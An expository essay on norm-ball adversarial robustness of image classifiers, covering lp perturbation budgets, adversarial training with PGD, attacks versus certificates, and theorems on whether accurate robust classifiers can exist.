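# Norm-ball adversarial robustness: its limits, its cost in accuracy, and coherence as an alternative

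## What norm-ball robustness asks of a classifier

An image classifier is a function that takes an image's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts the network's numerical weights until it labels a large set of examples correctly. Such a network can be very accurate on ordinary images and still mislabel an *adversarial example*, an input deliberately altered to cause an error, often too slightly for a person to notice. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in neural networks in 2013. Norm-ball robustness is the property researchers have studied most in response. A classifier has it at a given input if no change below a fixed numerical size alters the label.

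In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy started with a photograph that GoogLeNet, Google's image classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They changed each pixel value by 0.007, equivalent to the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, in whichever direction increased the network's error. The new image looks like the same panda to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

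Their explanation of why such small changes are enough is mostly arithmetic. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. If an attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum increases by εmn. Each input moves by only ε, but the change in the sum grows with the number of inputs, and an image has thousands.

### Norms and budgets

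To say how large a change is, researchers treat the image as a list of numbers and measure the difference between two lists with an ℓp norm, (Σ|vᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three versions in common use, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1:

- ℓ0 counts how many pixels differ, however much each has moved.
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance: the square root of the sum of the squared differences.
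- ℓ∞ is the largest difference at any one pixel, however many pixels have moved.

The *norm ball* around an image contains every image within a distance ε of it, and ε is the adversary's *budget*. A common choice is the ℓ∞ norm with a budget of 8/255. Image files usually store brightness in whole levels from 0 to 255, so this budget lets every pixel move by up to eight levels, all at the same time. Take four grey pixels with the values 120, 64, 200 and 31. The value 120 may become anything from 112 to 128, and the other three have the same freedom. Two possible changes show how the norms differ:

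| Change to the four pixels | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +8, −8, +8, −8 | 4 | 16/255 | 8/255 | Yes |
| 0, 0, +16, 0 | 1 | 16/255 | 16/255 | No |

The two changes, one to every pixel and one to a single pixel, have the same ℓ2 norm, but only the first lies within the ℓ∞ ball.

The size of the perturbation budget is a convention. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard of robust classifiers and fixed the budgets at 8/255 (ℓ∞) and 0.5 (ℓ2) for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny photographs, and at 4/255 (ℓ∞) for ImageNet, a collection of larger ones. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, which makes 3,072 numbers. On the usual 0-to-255 scale, the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change one of those numbers by 127, or all of them by a little over two. An ℓ∞ ball contains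 the ℓ2 ball of the same radius, as Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) point out in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, but with these two CIFAR budgets neither ball contains the other, so a result for one norm does not carry over to the other without further argument.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and adversarial training

Write F(x) for the label that the classifier gives to an input x, and y for the true label. For a random draw (x, y) from the data:

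Clean accuracy = Pr[ F(x) = y ]

Robust accuracy = Pr[ F(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε ]

Since δ = 0 is one of the permitted changes, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Robust accuracy requires a label to be both correct and stable, and a classifier can meet either requirement without the other. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) notes that a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly stable but useless. It also describes a toy task in which a classifier can be accurate but unstable. The task is to tell images of a vertical line from images of a horizontal one, and the vertical images are also very slightly brighter all over. A linear classifier that adds up the pixel values gets every image right, but a barely perceptible change in brightness changes its answer. In a four-pixel version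 of the task, a more flexible classifier that responds to the direction of the line also gets every image right, and an attacker has to change the line visibly to fool it. Clean accuracy therefore can't distinguish the two classifiers.

Ordinary training minimises a loss L, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst input in the ball. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the objective in the form that is now standard, with θ for the network's weights:

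min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Mądry and colleagues approximate the inner maximum, which is the attacker's problem, with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point in the ball, computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that has left the ball, and repeats. The trainer then works on the outer minimum by updating the weights on the altered images instead of the originals. On CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of two pixel levels each, within a budget of eight levels. A wide network's accuracy on clean images was 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 45.8% under their strongest attack.

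Training on random noise of the same size does not achieve this. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a standard network misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples. A network trained with random noise of plus or minus ε on each pixel still misclassified 86.2%, while one trained on adversarial examples misclassified 17.9%. Random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out in a weighted sum, whereas an attacker chooses changes that add up.

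### Why attacks and certificates bound robust accuracy from opposite sides

Robust accuracy is defined over every point in the ball, which is too many to check. Around a typical CIFAR-10 image, the 8/255 ball contains about 17³⁰⁷² distinct image files, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. Random sampling helps little. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. According to Croce and colleagues, exact computation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so the running time of every known exact method grows very rapidly with the size of the problem.

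Researchers estimate robust accuracy by attacking the classifier. If an attack finds an altered image inside the ball that the classifier gets wrong, the classifier has failed on that test image. Such an image may exist even if the attack doesn't find it, so the share of test images that survive is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower it. The same network, trained by Mądry and colleagues, scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

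Some of these drops have been far larger. Defensive distillation, an early defence that trains a second network on the outputs of a first, appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, until Carlini and Wagner designed attacks that succeeded on every image. The leaderboard now uses AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, and its figures still change, but much less. An April 2026 copy of RobustBench lists a classifier called MeanSparse at 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 73.10% under a later attack adapted to its design. The lower figure put it below a 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues, which led the CIFAR-10 table with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy.

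A *certificate* is a proof that the label does not change anywhere in the ball around a given input. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, call a certifier sound if it never issues a false proof. The share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified by a sound certifier is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because a practical certifier may fail to find a proof for an input that is robust. Suppose that among 100 test images, an attack defeats 40 and a sound certifier certifies 45 that are correctly classified. Robust accuracy on those images is then between 45% and 60%, with 15 images undecided. Some certifiers can always decide whether an input is robust given enough time, but they are slow. Mangal and colleagues cite methods that needed up to five minutes per image to decide at most 80% of cases on a small network.

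When robustness is measured by testing a classifier against known attacks, a stronger attack can later overturn the result. A certificate rules out all successful attacks inside its norm ball, including those not yet invented, but guarantees nothing outside it.

### Why researchers settled on the norm ball

Researchers wanted classifiers to ignore changes people cannot see, and they first used a small ℓp ball as a proxy for those changes. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that, because an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, there is no good reason for a classifier to respond to a change smaller than this at every pixel. A bound on the ℓ∞ norm expresses this condition, since the norm measures the largest change at any pixel.

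The argument does not cover a budget of 8/255, which is eight times the smallest step. Croce and colleagues instead justify the usual budgets as values at which the true label should stay the same. That is a weaker claim than invisibility, and it is an assumption about the data that needs checking.

Researchers have kept using the norm ball because it is convenient. A computer can check whether an image lies in the ball by subtracting the original image and measuring the difference, with no human judge. It can also move an image that falls outside the ball back in, which PGD requires at every step. The ball also makes a defence falsifiable, since one misclassified image inside it refutes the claim that the classifier is robust throughout that ball. Carlini and colleagues emphasize this advantage but concede that the ball is a highly limited model of real attackers. Mangal and colleagues add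 that nobody can define similarity of meaning precisely enough to use in proofs. A second neural network could judge whether two images look alike, but an attacker might fool both networks at once.

None of this shows that the norms match human perception. Carlini and Wagner said at the time that no distance measure matches it perfectly. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) objects that a slight rotation, which people hardly notice, can produce a huge ℓp distance.

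### Every classifier has a boundary

No useful classifier can be robust at every possible input, if robust means that the label never changes within ε of that input. Suppose a classifier labels image A "cat" and image B "dog". We can turn A into B gradually, in steps no larger than ε, and the label must change at some step. The images before and after that step are within ε of each other but have different labels, so the classifier is not robust at either of them.

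The argument applies to any classifier that assigns more than one label, provided the input space is connected, meaning that small steps lead from any input to any other. Images with pixel values anywhere between 0 and 1 form such a space. So do image files, which store pixel values in discrete levels, because changing one pixel by one level at a time leads from any file to any other. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 per step, getting from one image to another takes at most 32 steps.

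Robust accuracy, however, counts only inputs that the data distribution produces, and most of the images between a cat and a dog are blends that no camera would take. A boundary that runs through such blends does not lower robust accuracy. Göpfert and colleagues define the *margin loss* as the share of the data that lies within ε of a decision boundary. Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy minus the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within ε of its boundary.

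That share is large for current classifiers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled 98 robust classifiers for CIFAR-10, with average clean accuracy of 87.49% and average robust accuracy of 53.44%. On average, then, at least 34 of every 100 test images are classified correctly but lie within 8/255 of a decision boundary. The figure is about 20 for the leading entry on the April table.

Whether a better classifier could bring the number near zero depends partly on the data. If two inputs with different true labels lie less than 2ε apart, their balls overlap, and an image in the overlap would need both labels, so no classifier can be robustly right about both inputs. If the classes are farther apart than that, a boundary can fit between the balls. The dispute over robust classifiers is therefore about how much of the data must lie near a boundary, either for any classifier or for those that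 training can produce.

### Existence, learning and the choice of target

Some theorists argue that for many kinds of data, no classifier can be both accurate and robust, because in high-dimensional spaces nearly every point can lie close to an error unless the set of errors is very small. Mangal and colleagues hold that such a classifier does exist if inputs with different labels lie at least 2ε apart, a condition they consider realistic for image data.

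Even if a robust classifier exists, it may not be possible to learn it from a realistic amount of data and computation. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a large enough network can represent a robust function, but that no theorem guarantees training will find it. Mądry and colleagues expected larger networks to close much of the gap, since a boundary that goes around whole balls has to be more intricate than one that only separates points. Others argue that robust learning needs far more data or computation than ordinary learning, even where a robust classifier exists.

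A classifier that is robust in the norm ball may still not be the one we want. Carlini and colleagues treat the ball as a useful minimum, arguing that a classifier that fails there will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) asks researchers to identify a realistic attacker or state some other reason before they adopt the rule that changes must be small. Goodfellow (2018) prefers a definition of adversarial examples that does not require the change to be small. Advocates of coherence would keep the idea that similar inputs deserve similar labels, but would judge similarity by how well people can tell the inputs apart rather than by a norm.

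## The case that no classifier can be robust

Every classifier with more than one label has a decision boundary. Several theorists have tried to prove the much stronger claim that, for any classifier, nearly all inputs lie close to a boundary or an error. Their proofs depend on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional spaces. Whether the proofs apply to photographs depends on how photographs are spread through the space of possible images.

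### Concentration and isoperimetry on the Boolean cube

The simplest example is the set of all strings of 10,000 bits, with every string equally likely. Mathematicians call this set the Boolean cube and measure the distance between two strings by counting the places where they differ.

A uniformly random string of 10,000 bits has 5,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 50, so only about one string in 740 has more than 5,150 ones. Let A be the set of strings with at most 5,000 ones, which is about half of all strings. Any string with up to 5,150 ones can be moved into A by changing at most 150 ones to zeros. So more than 99.8% of all strings are within 150 changes of A, although two random strings typically differ in about 5,000 places. The number of changes needed grows only with the square root of the length, so for a million bits 1,500 changes are enough, which is 0.15% of the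 string instead of 1.5%.

The same holds for any set that contains half the strings, not just A. This follows from an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shapes have the least surface for their size. In ordinary space that shape is a ball. On the Boolean cube it is also a ball, meaning all strings within some distance of a given string, and A is the ball around the string of 10,000 zeros. If we enlarge a set by adding every string within one change of it, then within two, and so on, a ball grows at least as slowly as any other set of the same size. The theorem therefore applies to any classifier, however complicated its boundary.

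The same reasoning applies to a classifier's errors. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of the strings. Among sets of that size, the one with the fewest strings near it is again a ball, the strings with at most about 4,884 ones, and half the cube lies within about 116 changes of it. An attacker who can change about 116 bits can therefore cause an error on at least half of all inputs, wherever the original errors are. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody proved this more generally in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018): for any classification problem on uniformly distributed strings of n bits, a number of changes proportional to √n is enough to raise the error rate from 1% to 50%.

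### Dai and Gifford's theorem about all images

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, extended the argument to images. An image with n × n pixels and h colour channels is a list of n²h channel values. At 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, a common input size, the list has 150,528 entries. Dai and Gifford treat every possible image as a point in a network called a Hamming graph, where two images are linked if they differ in exactly one channel value. The length of the shortest path between two images is then the number of channel values in which they differ, which is their ℓ0 distance.

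They call a class *interesting* if it contains at least one image and at most half of all possible images. Classes don't overlap, so at most one class can be too large to qualify.

An image in an interesting class C is safe if every image within k steps is also in C. The safe images form the core of C. Adding all neighbours to the core k times brings in only images from C, so the enlarged core cannot be bigger than C. Lawrence Harper's isoperimetric theorem sets a minimum rate at which any set in a Hamming graph grows when neighbours are added this way. With k = c√h·n + 2 steps, the core grows by a factor of more than e^(2c²)/2, so it must have started with less than 2e^(−2c²) of the images in C.

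By Theorem 1, for any classifier and any c above zero, changing c√h·n + 2 channel values is enough to alter the label of all but a fraction 2e^(−2c²) of an interesting class. With c = 1.5, a 224 × 224 colour image needs about 584 changes, or 0.39% of its values. The core grows at least 45-fold in that many steps, so at most 2.2% of the class is safe. For an image ten times as wide and ten times as high, the share of values that must change falls to 0.04%. The theorem covers any rule for assigning labels, including a person sorting images by eye, and Dai and Gifford use that case to draw conclusions about human vision.

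An attacker who changes 584 values may move each of them across the whole brightness range. Other norms give different results:

| How the change is measured | Size sufficient for all but 2.2% of an interesting class | Largest possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Channel values altered (ℓ0) | 584 | 150,528 |
| Whole pixels altered | 338 | 50,176 |
| Straight-line distance (ℓ2), 8-bit images | 6.0 | 388 |
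| Largest change to any value (ℓ∞) | 1, the full range | 1 |

For ℓ2, Theorem 1 gives a bound of only the square root of 584, about 24. Dai and Gifford's Theorem 3 tightens this by filling in the space between image files. Each file gets a small box of side 1/256 in the continuous cube, and every point in the box takes the file's label. The attacker moves from the file to a random point in its box, then to a box with a different label, then to that box's file. The first and last moves are each at most about 1.5 long. The middle move is at most c long for all but a fraction 2e^(−c²/2) of the class. With c = 3, that fraction is again 2.2%, and the total distance is about 6.0, compared with about 159 between two random images. A change of 6.0, spread evenly, moves each channel value by about four levels out of 255.

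Even so, the theorem does not rule out robustness at the budgets researchers use on CIFAR-10. For images of that size, the same formula gives 3.4, nearly seven times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. At a budget of 0.5, the theorem's upper limit on the fraction of the class that is safe is above 100%, so every image could be robust.

For ℓ∞ the theorem rules out nothing at any budget, because its bound approaches the full pixel range as p grows. A better proof about all classifiers couldn't change this at a budget of 8/255, because it would also have to hold for classifiers that are robust but useless. For example, a classifier could look at one channel value of one pixel and give one label if the value is 127 or less and another if it is 128 or more. A change of eight levels can change the label only when the value is within eight levels of the threshold, so about 94% of each class is robust.

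Where Theorem 1 does apply, its rate is the best possible. Dai and Gifford demonstrate this with a classifier that adds up all the channel values and assigns one of two labels depending on whether the total is below half the maximum. In a random image the total typically differs from half the maximum by an amount proportional to the image's width, and each altered value moves the total by at most 1. For 224 × 224 colour images, they guarantee that 80% of one of its classes withstands any 17 changes, while Theorem 1 implies that no classifier can have an interesting class of which 80% withstands 265. The constants are far apart, but both numbers grow in proportion to the width. So no universal theorem could show, for example, that a number of changes proportional to the logarithm of the width is always enough.

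The result is weak as an argument about photographs because it gives every possible image the same weight. The number of possible 224 × 224 colour images has about 362,500 digits, and nearly all of these images look like coloured static. If the class "cat" includes the norm balls around its photographs, as robustness requires, then photographs are a vanishingly small share of the class. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies just under its surface, so most images in the class are close to its boundary, as the theorem requires, while the photographs are at the centres of the balls, a safe distance from it. So the 2.2% that may be robust could include every photograph ever taken.

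### Bounded densities on the cube

A theorem about photographs has to weight images by how often they occur. In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) gave each class its own probability density on the cube of all images with n values, each between 0 and 1, and assumed that the density never exceeds some number U. A class spread evenly over the cube has U = 1, and a tightly clustered class has a much larger U.

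Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half the cube, and draw an image from it at random. The probability that the image is either misclassified already or within an ℓ2 distance ε of a different label is at least

1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

The paper prints 2π in the exponent, which a later study identified as a typo. The proof again starts from isoperimetry. The region with other labels fills at least half the cube, so the points within ε of it fill all but at most a fraction e^(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube. Safe images must lie in the remaining volume, and since the density is at most U, their total probability is at most U times that volume.

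With U = 1, a budget of ε = 1 already reaches more than 99% of the class in any number of dimensions. But U is very large for any class that occupies a small part of the cube. Suppose each of the 3,072 channel values in some class of CIFAR-10 images stays within half its range. The density must then reach at least 2³⁰⁷² somewhere, and the formula gives a negative probability until ε is about 26, which is 52 times the usual budget.

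Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge this way around their result and mention others. A classifier could answer "don't know" over most of the cube, although an attacker could then push images into that region. Adversarial examples might also exist but be computationally too hard to find. Their ℓ∞ bound is as weak as Dai and Gifford's, and a better proof could not strengthen it much, because they point to sets that nearly attain it.

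They also used an enlarged version of MNIST to test whether high dimension alone makes images vulnerable. They replaced each pixel of a digit with a b × b block of identical pixels. If an attacker with ℓ2 budget ε can fool every possible classifier of the original digits on some share of images, an attacker with budget bε can fool every possible classifier of the enlarged digits on the same share. The converse also holds. The digit's ℓ2 norm also grows by a factor of b, so robustness relative to the image's norm stays the same. The number of dimensions rises by a factor of b², but U rises just fast enough to cancel the effect.

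Networks with ordinary training nevertheless became easier to fool on the larger digits. For adversarially trained networks, the change needed to fool them doubled each time the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts. Shafahi and colleagues then compared 56 × 56 digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have nearly the same number of dimensions and also ten classes. Networks were far easier to fool on the photographs, with or without adversarial training. The researchers conclude that the complexity of the images matters more than their dimension, and suspect that part of the difference comes from a limit no classifier can escape. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ norm has risen greatly since then, which suggests caution about inferring such a limit from the networks of the time.

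### Theorems that start from a classifier's errors

In the theorems of Dai and Gifford and of Shafahi and colleagues, any change of label is a failure, even if the true label has changed too. But if the task is to sort images into bright and dark, the label should change when someone brightens a dark image past the threshold. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) avoid this problem in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* by counting an altered input as an adversarial example only if the classifier's label for it is wrong.

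They work with any space that has a distance and a probability distribution. When a set that holds at least half the probability is enlarged by a distance b, some probability may remain outside it. The concentration function α(b) is the largest amount that can remain, over all such sets. The space is concentrated if α(b) falls quickly as b increases.

If a classifier's error rate is greater than α(b), more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error. Suppose instead that at least half lie farther away. Enlarging that half by b would cover at least 1 − α(b) of the probability, leaving at most α(b) outside, which is too little to contain all the errors. Some input in that half would then be within b of an error, which is a contradiction. Once an attacker can cause errors on half the inputs, a slightly larger perturbation is enough to cause them on nearly all the rest.

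If a classifier of 224 × 224 colour images has a 1% error rate, and the images' channel values are all independent of each other, an attacker who may change 1,178 of the 150,528 values (0.8%) can cause an error on at least 99% of inputs. Mahloujifar and colleagues list many other concentrated spaces, including spheres, Gaussian distributions and the uniform distribution on a cube.

The result assumes that the data is concentrated and that the classifier makes some errors. Real classifiers do make errors. Photographs lack the independence assumed in the example, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, but a distribution can be concentrated without independence. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether image distributions are concentrated, and other researchers have since estimated the concentration of MNIST and CIFAR-10.

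An artificial dataset makes the role of errors especially clear. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies the task of telling points on one high-dimensional sphere from points on a larger sphere with the same centre. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) gives the radii as 1.0 and 1.3. A simple classifier that compares a point's distance from the centre with 1.15 makes no errors and is robust to any ℓ2 change smaller than 0.15.

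A trained network that makes even rare mistakes can be much less robust than a perfect classifier. Suppose that, in 5,000 dimensions, the network's errors form a cap covering one millionth of the inner sphere. Half the sphere then lies within about 0.07 of an error. Errors that cover the same area in any other shape are within that distance of at least as much of the sphere. A typical point is therefore less than half as far from a mistake as it would be from the perfect classifier's boundary. An attacker can reach the mistake without leaving the inner sphere, so the true label never changes.

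Gilmer and colleagues do not conclude that defence is impossible. In their view, the theorem shifts the question from why models are vulnerable to why they make any errors at all, and a successful defence would need better generalisation. They found that models trained on MNIST could be made more robust even at the error rates of the time. The theorem depends on the data being spread evenly over a sphere, and photographs are not distributed that way.

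For the two spheres, *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that its method learns a nearly perfect and robust classifier from a modest amount of data. The method relies on the fact that two random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, fails on the same data. Two random points on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, while an outer point and an inner point are about 1.64 apart, so the nearest example to an outer point is usually an inner one. Gilmer and colleagues had also found it extremely hard to train robust neural networks on this task in high dimensions, but concentration did not prevent a robust solution.

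### Images from a smooth generator

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes instead that images come from a generative model, which draws a list of random numbers from a Gaussian distribution and turns the list into an image. The space of these lists is called the latent space. The model must be smooth, meaning that a small change to the list makes only a small change to the image.

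Suppose each number in a Gaussian distribution has a standard deviation of 1. In any number of dimensions, if a region holds at least half the probability, at least 97.7% of the distribution lies within a distance of 2 of that region. Any classifier of the images also divides up the latent space, because each list of numbers produces an image and each image gets a label. If a label covers at most half the probability in the latent space, most lists with that label are within 2 of a list with another label. If the generator moves the image by at most L for each unit moved in the latent space, an attacker can change the label of most of these images with an ℓ2 change of at most 2L. Fawzi and colleagues derive upper limits of this kind on the robustness of any classifier. They also prove that some perturbations fool several classifiers at once if all of them have low error.

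The result applies to images that look like photographs instead of static, so it is more relevant than a count of all possible files. But it assumes that real images come from such a generator with a small L. A smooth generator that draws from a single Gaussian cannot leave an empty gap between cats and dogs, because moving through the latent space from a point that produces a cat to one that produces a dog also produces everything in between. If real cats and dogs are separated by a gap, the generator can only approximate it by changing the image very quickly over a small part of the latent space, which makes L large and the bound weak. Nobody has shown whether natural images have such gaps or fit a generator with a small L.

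### Testing the assumptions on real images

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested whether image classes are as spread out as these theorems require. They used three datasets: photographs of vegetable seeds (VegSeed, 15 classes), photographs of food (Food-30, 30 classes), and synthetic images that a classifier must trace to one of ten image generators (ResynthDB). They shrank the same images to several resolutions to vary the number of dimensions without changing the subject matter.

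Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues based their test on a 2023 theorem by Pal, Sulam and Vidal. According to the theorem, a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised, meaning that nearly all its probability fits into a volume that shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions n grows. They drew the smallest box around each class, with its sides along the directions in which the class varies most and least, and computed λ = −ln(volume)/n. A class that fills the unit cube would have λ near zero.

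The average for VegSeed rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. In a cube with sides of length 1, boxes with these values have sides with geometric means of 0.45 and 0.05, respectively. The average rose from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB.

Such classes are far too localised for the bound of Shafahi and colleagues to apply. When λ is 0.80, the formula could give a positive probability only for a mean squared change of about 0.25 per channel value, which is roughly the same as moving every value by half the brightness range. The attacks in the study needed mean squared changes thousands of times smaller.

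The evidence that λ rises with resolution is weaker than the evidence that it is large. Most classes had only a few hundred original images, which were expanded to at least 30,000 per class with flips, rotations, crops and other alterations. Images at 96 × 96 have 27,648 dimensions, so each class had barely more images than dimensions. A box around so few points will be too narrow in many directions. At 32 × 32, there were about ten images per dimension, and λ was already large enough to defeat the bound.

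Localisation removes this argument against robust classifiers but doesn't prove that they exist, because two small classes can still lie next to each other. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the separation between real image classes generally intractable to assess, so they tested networks with attacks instead. They trained 192 networks, covering four architectures, four training or defence methods, four resolutions and the three datasets. For each network, they searched for the smallest change that would fool it on 90% of the images it had labelled correctly. The table gives the results for the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolutions. The mean squared changes are in millionths, and the ℓ2 distances are calculated from them.

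| Dataset | Mean squared change, 64 × 64 | Mean squared change, 400 × 400 | ℓ2 distance, 64 × 64 | ℓ2 distance, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 667 | 43 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 316 | 57 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 71 | 3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

As resolution rose, the change needed per channel value fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20. Attacks that had to produce one particular wrong label needed on average two to four times the mean squared change of attacks that could produce any wrong label, but they also became easier at higher resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call this pattern a curse of dimensionality.

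The total ℓ2 distance, which a norm ball limits, however, rose with image size on all three datasets, so an attacker with a fixed ℓ2 budget would have found the large images harder to attack. A fixed budget is stricter for a large image because it has to cover more pixels. The change per value is probably the better guide to what a person would notice, and by that measure the networks did become more fragile.

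Geometry alone does not explain why classifiers of larger images are more fragile. A classifier of 256 × 256 images could average each 4 × 4 block of pixels into one and pass the result to a 64 × 64 network. Averaging cannot increase the mean squared change, so an attacker would need at least as large a change per value as against the small network. On VegSeed, attacking the most robust 64 × 64 network required a change of 667 millionths, compared with only 74 millionths for the most robust 256 × 256 network. Shrinking the image first should therefore have preserved most of the lost robustness, but it would have lost whatever clean accuracy the finer detail provides. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the fragility comes from geometry, the data or the networks. The averaging argument suggests that much of it comes from what the networks learn to do with the extra detail.

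## The case that robust classifiers exist but are hard to learn

The impossibility theorems apply to data that is spread widely through the space of images. If gaps separate the classes instead, a short argument shows that an accurate and robust classifier exists. The argument doesn't show how to learn that classifier from examples, and doing so may take far more data, larger networks or more computation than ordinary learning.

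### Separated classes

Suppose that any two inputs with different true labels are more than 2ε apart, where ε is the attacker's budget. Consider a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class, where a class includes every input that could ever belong to it. If an attacker moves a cat image by at most ε, the result is within ε of a cat image but more than ε from every dog image, because otherwise the original would have been within 2ε of a dog image. The classifier therefore still labels it "cat". The same argument applies to every pair of classes, so this classifier has 100% clean accuracy and 100% robust accuracy.

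Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, proved that an accurate and robust classifier exists when classes are separated, for any number of classes and any measure of distance. Nobody can run the classifier from their proof, since it needs a complete list of the possible examples of each class. A nearest-neighbour classifier that has only its training examples can fail on separated classes, as it does on two concentric spheres.

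To find out whether real classes are separated, Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. Their datasets included SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses only some of ImageNet's classes.

| Dataset | Budget used in experiments | Twice the budget | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
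|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance in the table is more than twice the budget. The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images, because of a duplicate with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet also has a few duplicates and noisy images. The result also holds for some larger budgets, such as the 0.3 used in many MNIST experiments, since twice that is still below 0.737.

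The smallest distance between classes in a sample can only overestimate the true one, because adding images can lower it but never raise it. None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images lies within 0.220 of a training image from another class, which suggests that close pairs are rare. If 0.03% of all images from the same distribution were that close, a test set of this size would include none of them only about one time in 20. But this compares the test images with 50,000 training images, not with every image that could belong to another class. Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements do not prove perfect robustness over the whole distribution, but they expect close pairs to be rare enough that a classifier could still do very well on these test sets.

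The ℓ∞ norm also makes separation easy. A distance of 0.212 means that the largest difference between two images in any of their 3,072 channel values is 54 levels out of 255. Two unrelated photographs will nearly always differ by that much somewhere, whatever they show, so the large distances partly reflect how thinly 50,000 images cover the space. The measurements are still evidence against the explanation that benchmark scores are low because images from different classes are so close together that their norm balls overlap.

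### Data concentrated in a tiny part of the space

A robust classifier doesn't need strict separation, since a few close pairs would lower its accuracy only slightly. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, looked for weaker conditions. They proved that a robust classifier requires at least one class to be localised in a tiny volume, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues later tested on images. This is because an input is safe from an attacker only if it lies more than ε from the edge of its label's region. In high dimensions, removing everything within ε of the edge removes almost the whole region. For example, shortening the radius of a ball by 1% in 3,072 dimensions leaves only about four parts in 100 trillion of its volume. A class that a classifier handles robustly has to fit into the small volume that remains.

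Small volume alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore also limit how much the classes overlap. Suppose each class has a core region that contains all but a fraction δ of its probability, and at most a fraction γ of any class lies within 2ε of another class's core. Then some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ. If 1% of each class lies outside its core and 2% lies within 2ε of another core, a robust accuracy of 97% is possible in any number of dimensions.

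Their example uses the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, where concentration of measure is strong. The first class lies within 0.1 radians of a fixed point P, with its probability concentrated towards P. The second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no limit here, because it depends on the first class's maximum density, which is infinite at P. A robust classifier is also easy to find. In high dimensions, nearly all of the second class lies at close to a right angle (about 1.57 radians) from P. A boundary 0.8 radians from P is therefore at least 0.7 radians from nearly every input in both classes.

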